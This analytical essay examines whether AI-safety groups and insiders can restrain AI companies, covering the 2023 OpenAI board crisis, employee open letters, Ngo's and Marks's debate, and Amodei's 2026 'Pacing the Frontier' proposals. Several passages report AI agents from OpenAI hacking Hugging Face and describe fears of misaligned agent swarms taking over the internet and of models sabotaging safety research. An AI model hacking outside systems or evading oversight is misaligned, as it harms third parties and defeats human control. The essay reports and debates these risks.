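This does not prove that directors who care about safety cannot restrain an AI company, although people often cite it as proof. OpenAI's interim chief executive said the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety, and Toner later said that Altman had repeatedly withheld information from the directors. The directors also explained themselves very badly. Employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the board told them almost nothing that might have outweighed the loss of that money. If the directors had published their evidence,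 more of the staff might have supported them.

The board's legal control gave it little power once the staff could move to Microsoft, where the directors had no vote. The employees had far more leverage than the board, and they used it to bring Altman back.

### Resignations and employee letters

In May 2024, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned as leaders of OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, but it broke up the team less than a year later.

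Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, had left the month before. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected that refusing would cost him shares that made up most of his family's wealth. After journalists revealed the terms, OpenAI said it would not take back shares from former employees, and it released most of them from the agreements.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others, nearly all of them current or former OpenAI employees, published an open letter on the right to warn about AI. They asked companies not to forbid criticism, to let staff report risks anonymously to directors and regulators, to encourage open debate, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. In 2025 California passed a law that protects staff who report catastrophic risks and requires the largest developers to set up an anonymous internal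 channel. The signatories may deserve only part of the credit for the law, but in both cases insiders provided the information and journalists or legislators then forced the change.

Employees can sometimes stop a particular project. In 2018 about 4,000 people at Google objected to Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google did not renew it. Other contractors carried on the work, and in 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

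A similar campaign in 2026 achieved less. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not let its models be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies to resist the same pressure, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon anyway.

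"Pacing the Frontier", an appeal with signatories from more companies, appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed it at launch, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures within a few days. The signatories included Sutskever, now at Safe Superintelligence, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

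The AI company employees who signed the letter wanted the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted those tools in case a slowdown ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), so someone could sign while believing that companies should continue at full speed for now. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) made the letter sound more radical than it was.

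OpenAI endorsed the letter in a statement quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and said AI development might at some point speed up so much that the world would need to pace it. Altman said something similar on a podcast, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He also said the hacking incident had forced OpenAI to pause training, so the letter probably did not cause that pause. The US-China talks that September did not produce any limits on training either.

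The letter provides little evidence of how much leverage employees have over their employers, because the signatories asked their employers for nothing and some of them were senior executives. More than a thousand people who could have raised the subject at work thought it worth writing to the government.

### ControlAI's case against seeking influence

ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* gives the fullest argument by any of the four groups against seeking influence inside companies. The DIP, or Direct Institutional Plan, is ControlAI's plan to brief everyone in the democratic process. ControlAI thinks a plan should deal with the whole problem, be open about its aims, work better as more people join, and strengthen democratic institutions. It argues that putting trusted people into powerful jobs meets none of these criteria.

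One of its objections is that there are very few such jobs, so organisations with the same goal compete for them and may undermine one another. Once the posts are full, another donor or volunteer adds almost nothing, whereas a public campaign can always use the support of another lawmaker or country. This is a good argument about board seats, since OpenAI had only four in 2018, but it applies less well to ordinary employees, whose numbers made them strong enough to overrule a board in 2023.

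ControlAI also objects to secrecy, arguing that people who want influence have a reason to hide how worried they are. It cites the example of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and others. The paper does not mention extinction, though Amodei and Christiano both discussed it elsewhere.

Open Philanthropy did publish its reasons for the OpenAI grant, and it disclosed that Amodei and Christiano were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. But what Karnofsky said in board meetings remains private. Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. People who replied to his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026) discussed how far he had softened his public writing because he was now a director.

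ControlAI's most fundamental objection is that this approach bypasses voters. It says Open Philanthropy tried to put a small group of people it trusted in charge of AI, first at OpenAI, then at Anthropic, and also in Washington through think tanks that placed advisers in government. ControlAI's history also wrongly includes the FTX Future Fund among those that helped found Anthropic, since the fund began in 2022, after the company.

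The objection still has some force even if the trusted people are honest and capable, because nobody elected them and the citizens who would bear the risk cannot remove them. This is a reason not to rely on insiders, but it is no reason to do without them, since an engineer can make a model less likely to deceive its users without taking away anyone's vote.

ControlAI makes a related complaint about evaluators such as METR. If one of them finds that a model is extremely dangerous, it reports the result to a company or a government and hopes that someone will act, but nothing forces the company to stop. ControlAI's own briefings have the same limitation. The group can persuade a lawmaker that superintelligence might kill everyone, but then it has to hope that enough other people will pass a law.

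### Did safety researchers speed AI up?

If Richard Ngo is right, alignment work inside AI companies can do harm as well as fail. Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that researchers who joined companies to work on alignment did much of the work that made AI more capable and easier to sell.

Ngo's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind of answer people prefer. Alignment researchers saw RLHF as a first step towards making AI do what people want. It also turned models that only continued text into useful assistants. In his account, this happened at three companies.

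| Company | Work presented as alignment research | Product it led to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | InstructGPT and WebGPT | ChatGPT |
| DeepMind | Sparrow | Gemini |
| Anthropic | A general language assistant | Claude |

OpenAI found that human raters preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. ChatGPT then brought many billions of dollars into the field. Ngo thinks researchers at each company told themselves that someone else would build such a system if they didn't, when the most likely builder was another group of alignment researchers using the same excuse.

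Ngo also criticises the "overhang" argument, which says that if companies hold back on one ingredient of AI, such as spending, they might later increase it very quickly and cause a dangerous jump in capabilities. It concludes that making progress now is safer because it uses up the easy gains. Ngo replies that people applied this argument to one ingredient after another, until little was left that could slow AI development later. Altman also used the argument to defend fast progress, saying it would avoid a surplus of computing power. Ngo stopped believing him after hearing that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories.

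Ngo accuses people of misleading themselves about why they were speeding up AI, and colleagues of being too afraid of powerful people to say so. He includes himself, and says that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. He does not claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world.

Some of his evidence is disputed. Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had a similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, points out that OpenAI had trained InstructGPT to please the people who judged it, so their preference for it probably exaggerates the improvement. Another reader noted that Yudkowsky, a critic of OpenAI, had praised a follow-up paper for measuring how far developers could push the method before it broke down. This surprised Ngo, who said it moved him a little towards seeing the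 work as a reasonable bet at the time.

His argument gives the groups a reason to stay out of AI companies even if the companies would welcome them. He says he is more excited about the movement to pause AI than about the rest of the alignment community, because the movement has the courage to confront the companies. But he thinks it isn't clear enough about which of its strategies might help someone gain dictatorial power.

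### The case for working inside

Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to supervise AI systems, wrote a careful reply to Ngo. He accepts that alignment work almost inevitably makes models more commercially valuable, because an assistant that ignores instructions is a bad product. But he thinks Ngo simply assumes that the safety benefits were close to zero.

Marks points out that today's AI systems could "wreak a large amount of havoc" but mostly don't. Many of them write out rough versions of their reasoning, which developers can monitor. They can also help people investigate incidents and do alignment work. He suspects earlier safety research contributed to all of this, though he admits some of it was luck.

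He hopes that developers can use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. Small improvements are very valuable on that plan. If a model is slightly less likely to sabotage safety research, for example, people can rely on it slightly more when they build its successor. Ngo replied that nobody can measure how close a model is to taking over, so the plan would appear to work until the day it failed. Their disagreement about past research therefore depends partly on whether gradual progress can solve alignment. MIRI also doubts that it can.

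Marks is much less enthusiastic about joining a company to influence its leaders. He calls the case for employing safety-minded people as political leverage "currently weak". He says Anthropic's leaders usually respond to good arguments, so better evidence would do more than extra pressure. If they have fooled him about this, he adds, they would probably fool a newcomer too. He also expects employees to lose influence quickly as AI takes over more of their research. Marks leads a safety team, so this is a significant concession to the groups that want a halt. The loss of influence is a particular problem for anyone who plans to stay quiet for years and object at the decisive moment, because the company may not need its staff very much by then.

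Another reply to Ngo gives a simpler defence, that somebody is going to build AI and "the people who build AI should care about X-risk", meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. If everyone who is frightened resigns, only people who aren't will be left. This argument is persuasive as long as other people would build AI anyway, so a successful treaty would make it irrelevant.

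Insiders have also made it easier to talk about existential risk. A former member of DeepMind's communications staff recalled that the company used to steer researchers away from questions about it and suggest that they dismiss it as science fiction. After months of internal argument, the guidance changed and the safety team began to publish more. The resistance had come from middle managers rather than senior leaders. The former employee also said that things improved as the subject became more respectable outside the company, so campaigners may have helped the insiders without meaning to.

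OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which Christiano has joined, has the nearest thing to a formal veto. The committee is part of the nonprofit that controls the company, and under an agreement with California's attorney general, it can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Christiano estimates the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He believes companies can do a lot to reduce it on their own, but thinks they would need domestic and international coordination to reduce it to an acceptable level.

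People who replied to his statement listed several limits on the committee. It can block a release, but much of the danger may come from training a model and using it inside the company. Nine people, including Altman, sit on both the nonprofit's board and the company's, so the nonprofit may not be very independent of the company. And after the events of November 2023, nobody can be sure that a formal power at OpenAI would hold if staff and investors opposed its use.

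The committee's power also rests partly on outside pressure. OpenAI needed permission from the attorneys general of California and Delaware to restructure. According to Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 update* (2026), the attorneys general obtained 20 concessions in return, including a requirement that directors consider only OpenAI's mission in safety and security decisions. They can also monitor the company through regular meetings with the nonprofit's board and senior staff, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*. State attorneys general already had authority over the nonprofit in 2023, but a director who wants to halt a release can now point to written commitments that the directors who dismissed Altman did not have.

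### A considered choice or a closed door

People who cannot get a position inside an AI company have a motive to decide that working inside one is pointless. That motive probably does not explain why ControlAI and MIRI doubted relying on the companies, because both had these doubts while they still had contacts in the industry. PauseAI is harder to judge because it never had an opportunity to work inside the companies that it could have turned down.

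The cases also support the groups' conclusion, at least for the goal of halting development. People who want AI companies to test their models better, protect whistleblowers or write clearer safety policies have good reasons to work inside one, but those who want development to stop for years have much less reason to. Even a majority of OpenAI's board could not keep its chief executive out for a week, and Anthropic's founders felt unable to stop while others continued.

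ControlAI goes further and treats inside work as almost worthless, which looks more like a justification. It dwells on cases where insiders failed or contributed to the race and says little about what they improved. It also faults evaluators for relying on someone else to act, though its own plan has the same weakness.

If OpenAI invited someone from ControlAI to join its Safety and Security Committee, ControlAI's response would help show whether its objections to working inside AI companies are sincere. If they are, it should be able to say beforehand what would make the seat worth taking, such as power over training runs and the freedom to warn the public. If it accepted a weak seat as soon as one was offered, it would look as though it had objected only because it couldn't get one. If it raised its demands each time OpenAI met them, it would seem to have ruled out inside work regardless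 of the evidence. *Designing the DIP* does not say what powers would be enough.

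## Do people with access reach different conclusions?

The three explanations lead to different expectations about what the groups would do if their circumstances changed.

| Main reason for going public | The groups gain influence inside AI companies | The companies become trustworthy | Alignment turns out to be easier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distrust | Little change | They rely more on promises and private persuasion | They worry less about competence, but just as much about motives |
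| Lack of access or leverage | They move effort from legislators to companies | Little change | Little change |
| Coordination problem | Little change | They still want a treaty, but it is easier to negotiate | A race is less dangerous, so a treaty matters less |

The last column is the least useful for telling the explanations apart. If alignment were easy, MIRI would have much less reason to want a halt, whatever method it had planned to use.

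Nobody has given the groups enough influence, or behaved well enough, to test the table properly. But people with very different levels of access to AI companies have said what they want done about superintelligence. In autumn 2026 the leaders of several companies also began asking for a slowdown, which might have given the groups a reason to trust them more.

### Who wants an international slowdown

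If people asked for an international halt only because AI companies ignored them, hardly anyone who works at an AI company or has a stake in one would ask for it. The table below sorts eight prominent people by whether they are part of the industry and whether they support an internationally enforced halt or slowdown.

| | Supports one | Rejects one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Works at or invests in a leading AI company | Dario Amodei (slowdown only), Demis Hassabis | Marc Andreessen |
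| Has left, or never worked at one | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Daniel Kokotajlo | Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor |

The people in the middle column want different things. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, but wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Hassabis has said he would support a pause. Hinton and Bengio signed FLI's Statement, which would not restrict today's AI. Bengio also founded a nonprofit that is trying to build a safer kind of AI. Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible.

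Andreessen, whose venture capital firm has invested in OpenAI and xAI, wrote in 2023 that any slowdown in AI would cause deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists from Princeton, reject drastic restrictions for another reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that governments should make society more resilient instead of limiting who can build powerful systems.

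Access does not determine which conclusion people reach, since both rows contain supporters and opponents. It may affect how much people ask for. Amodei's slowdown would let his company keep training models, while Kokotajlo's pause would stop that training.

Hinton and Bengio also have more access than the table shows. Hinton taught Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, and either man could presumably get a meeting with any of the chief executives. They still want a prohibition, which counts against the idea that people ask for one because they can't get meetings. But eight people chosen for their fame are not a fair sample, and the table has a more serious problem than its size.

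### Beliefs that cost people their access

People who come to fear superintelligence often leave the companies trying to build it. Jacob Coxon spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model absorbs vast amounts of data. He worked first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he thought was more cautious, according to AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). In September 2026 he left the industry, and so lost his access, saying that neither company was acting responsibly.

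Kokotajlo similarly left OpenAI after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly. Hinton left Google in May 2023, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without worrying about the effect on the company. But he was also 75 and felt too old for technical work.

A few departures like these can make access look much more important than it is. Suppose an AI company has 100 employees and 20 come to want a halt. Half of those 20 resign, while only a tenth of the other 80 do. Of the 18 people who left, 10 want a halt (56%), compared with 10 of the 82 who stayed (12%). In a survey, the people who left would be more than four times as likely to want a halt, even though losing access had not changed anybody's mind.

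A job at an AI company can also change what someone believes. Richard Ngo has admitted that money and prestige helped draw him to OpenAI. These incentives probably became stronger at Anthropic in November 2026, when it went public in what The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* described as the biggest initial offering in history. An employee with shares has a lot to lose from a halt, and may find the arguments against one more convincing than she otherwise would.

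Following the same person over time avoids part of this problem. Amodei has run Anthropic since 2021, so his access has hardly changed, but he has come to support a slowdown. He still thinks one "made little sense" in 2023, but by September 2026 he thought it was necessary. His reasons concerned the danger rather than his role: AI had started to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

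Hinton's public position changed too. Just after leaving Google, he told CNN that he had not signed FLI's letter asking for a six-month pause, because China would not stop if Americans did. In 2025 he signed the Statement on Superintelligence. He had objected to one country stopping alone, so he may have changed his mind less than it seems.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei published his essay on 12 September 2026, four days after Coxon announced his resignation. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observed that the two men described nearly the same problem but disagreed about what to do. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as badly aligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet.

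He proposed a plan with three steps:

1. Every leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its own employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately. The evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not a finding just because it made the company look bad. Infobae pointed out that this lets other people check what Anthropic does but doesn't slow the company down. The steps that would slow it depend on its rivals and on governments. For the third step, Amodei raised the possibility of a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He compared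 it to the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles and placed it at the very edge of what is possible.

Amodei's explanation of why he changed his mind is also a reply to FLI's 2023 letter. He wrote that the question about a pause had always been what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 had little ability to deceive people or attack computers, so using them to study dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to study human psychology. Today's models misbehave in revealing ways, and he thinks an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

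This argument is reasonable for experiments on models, but less convincing for the other purposes a pause might have served. During a pause three years ago, governments could have started counting chips and negotiating inspections, since neither requires a model that lies.

Other company leaders endorsed the essay within a day or so. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised evaluators the same access. He also said that companies need not wait for legislation or for the exemption from competition law that Amodei had asked for. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reported that Elon Musk and Hassabis were also supportive. Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, backed the independent auditors but said that a handful of companies must not control AI.

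The United States and China, the two governments that MIRI most wants in a treaty, were hostile to calls for a slowdown. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported that President Trump refused to slow down because China would catch up, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". Amodei had described a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger to the world, and Beijing called the appeals for a slowdown fearmongering from a Cold War playbook.

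Those replies suggest that the problem extends beyond the companies. Several company heads had asked for a slower race, but neither government wanted to arrange one. Amodei's first step had more success, since the voluntary accord that the White House and six companies signed later that month recommended something similar to embedded evaluators.

### A year or two, or many years

Whether a slowdown needs China's cooperation depends largely on how long it has to last. If American companies' lead over the nearest Chinese company is longer than the time researchers need to make the next systems safe, the American companies could all stop for that time and still be ahead when they resumed. If the lead is shorter, they need either an agreement with China or a way to extend their lead.

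Amodei's extra year or two would already be too long if L is about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimate. That is presumably one reason he wants tighter export controls, which would increase L by slowing China down.

The AI Futures Project puts T much higher. Its researcher Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that reducing the risk to a very small level would take many years. The United States' lead is far shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

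He would have the United States pause AI research and development first, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. The group has published a plan for the resulting slowdown deal, called Plan A, and Lifland gives MIRI's draft treaty, which he calls Plan S, as an alternative. If China seemed determined to race no matter what it was offered, he would switch to Plan B, in which the United States resumes development as slowly as it can without losing and tries to slow China too.

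Under Plan A, Lifland wants the United States to stop before it has a deal, while PauseAI now says it would never ask for a unilateral pause. An early pause might persuade China that a deal was possible, but it would also use up some of the lead that Plan B relies on.

MIRI's estimate of T is higher still, since it thinks a halt might have to last decades. So the people who ask for the longest delay are also the most insistent on a treaty, seemingly as much because of their estimates of T as their temperament. But a chief executive's estimate may be tied to his job, since someone convinced that safety would take thirty years could hardly keep running Anthropic.

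### Amodei's second essay

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Only the first reason is about a race, so a treaty that reliably bound China would remove that reason but leave the other two.

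The essay outlines a law that would require companies to assess risks, undergo independent tests and admit embedded evaluators. The law would let the government block dangerous models, and a company that built a significantly better model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop the next one. Amodei also supported three bills on exports, including one to track Nvidia's chips more closely abroad. He wants to track chips in order to keep the American lead. MIRI's treaty would need the same ability to find chips, but MIRI would use it to end the race.

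Anthropic had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and would try applying a 14-day waiting period to itself. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", given that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Lifland agrees that waiting periods are promising, but his group's model suggests they would cause only short delays. Under the generous assumptions that the legal waiting period starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept to it throughout, would delay those milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. The six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research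 continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this last figure is slightly too low. All of these figures are middle values from a wide range of possible results.

Amodei and Lifland could both be right about the six-week delay. A delay can erase much of a company's lead over its rivals and still barely affect when the world gets dangerous AI. This one is a good reason to credit Anthropic with some sincerity, but it gives little reason to expect that sincere companies can solve the problem by acting individually.

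They also disagree about what to measure. Amodei would tie a company's progress to checkpoints, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. Once a model reached a certain level of capability, the company would need evidence that it had particular safety properties before going further. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power companies use for AI research, partly because nobody can yet assess risk well enough to avoid arguments over every decision.

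His group would eventually like outside assessors to enforce a maximum level of risk. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives the example of less than 1% existential risk per month. A company that stayed just under that limit would run a risk of about 11% over a year, so even strict domestic regulation could allow far more risk than MIRI would accept.

Hours after Amodei published his second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. If they mean it, solving alignment would not be enough for them either, which puts them a little closer than Amodei to FLI's Statement.

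### A plan for losing the argument

Some people who would like a global pause think its supporters are too dismissive of what companies could do without one. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, makes this case at length in *Against SURA* (2026). He uses "Plan A" loosely for any attempt at a global pause, and "Plan C" for a world in which those attempts fail.

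In Plan C, the companies that take alignment seriously stop together for as long as their joint lead over the next company allows. They spend that time on alignment research, then release what they hope is an aligned superintelligence just before the others catch up. They wait until the last moment because research on nearly superintelligent systems should teach them the most. Alexander calls the plan dangerous, but he cannot think of a much better one if the race continues.

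He argues against the view that every concerned company should stop alone and every concerned employee should resign, with no plan for what happens if the race continues. He calls this view SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". If the most careful companies stopped and their alignment researchers left, Plan C would depend on whoever remained.

The four groups hold this view only in part. PauseAI opposes a unilateral pause. Yudkowsky and Soares would like every AI company to stop, but MIRI puts its hopes in governments. Alexander's criticism is stronger about fallback plans. MIRI has its off switch, but a government would still have to use it. A group that expects superintelligence to kill everyone may see little point in planning for a company to build it carefully. Giving up Plan C by resigning is a serious loss to someone who thinks it has a 20% chance of working, but a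 very small one to someone who thinks it has almost none.

### The groups' campaigns after September

ControlAI's campaign did not change direction when Amodei published his first essay. The Sanders-Casar bill and the letter asking the British prime minister to support a ban both followed within two weeks. But campaigns like these take months to prepare, so their timing shows little about what ControlAI thought of the essay.

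In June, ControlAI warned that vague statements from AI companies are not wins. Amodei is much more specific in his essays, where he names evaluators and gives a number of days. But he also says explicitly that he does not want the halt ControlAI is asking for, so trusting his word more would not bring the two sides together and would only make ControlAI more certain that he means to continue.

FLI is closer to Amodei on one measure, because his waiting period is the kind of limit on recursive self-improvement that FLI demanded in September. FLI could back such a law without giving up its Statement, as it has done with other narrow measures.

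PauseAI divides leaders into the unaware, the trapped and the reckless, but Amodei does not fit this division very well. He asks for coordination, as a trapped leader would, but a trapped leader would welcome a treaty that stopped everyone, and Amodei considers a pause undesirable in itself. PauseAI would have to change his mind about the danger as well as offer him a way out of the race. MIRI would have the same difficulty, because a year or two of extra research is a small fraction of the time it thinks alignment needs.

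None of this shows what the groups would do with more access. Amodei offered desks and badges to evaluators such as METR, which check companies' safety work, not to campaigners who want those companies to stop developing AI.

Dario Amodei's second essay did not persuade the politicians who want a ban. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Casar, who wrote, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz granted that competition to be the most responsible company does some good, but called the standard Anthropic sets "woefully inadequate". He doubts that a company should join a race to superintelligence to improve how the other companies behave.

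### Plans that suit their authors

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and was about to sell shares to investors on the promise of a $30 trillion market. A plan in which every company slows down a little and none stops benefits the company in the lead.

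The groups' recommendations may also reflect their own positions. ControlAI's plan requires large donations to ControlAI, and PauseAI, which has volunteers and almost no money, recommends a volunteer movement. If people tend to recommend whatever they are in a position to do, a campaigner's confidence in campaigns is no more persuasive than a chief executive's confidence in careful companies.

MIRI has the best answer to this, because it turned to policy when its staff and donors were much better suited to alignment research. ControlAI can point to *Designing the DIP*, whose reasons do not depend on who carries out the plan, though ControlAI wrote them after choosing its side. PauseAI's answer is the weakest, because it has never had the means to do much else, but its interest in the conclusion does not make its argument wrong.

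It helps to look for people whose conclusions do not serve their own interests. The AI Futures Project is funded to produce forecasts and scenarios, runs no mass movement and sells no AI, and it still recommends an international deal similar to MIRI's. But Kokotajlo left OpenAI because he distrusted the company, and then started the project, so the group is not neutral either.

Leo Gao is perhaps better evidence, because he was still on OpenAI's technical staff when he spoke. He had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 employees' letter, which said that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. Gao went further than the letter. According to Axios, he compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that to survive, "we must coordinate to slow down".
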